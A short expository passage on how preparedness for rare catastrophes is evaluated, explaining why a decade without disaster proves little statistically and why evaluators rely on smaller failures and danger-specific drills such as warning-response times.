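Direct comparison is impossible for the worst events. Ten years without a catastrophe would give only limited reassurance, because there would be a 5% chance of that even if the true risk were 26% a year. Evaluators therefore have to rely on smaller failures and on drills that measure, for example, how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act. Each danger needs its own drill, because a faster response to stolen passwords may not carry over to an engineered virus, which requires different people and equipment.
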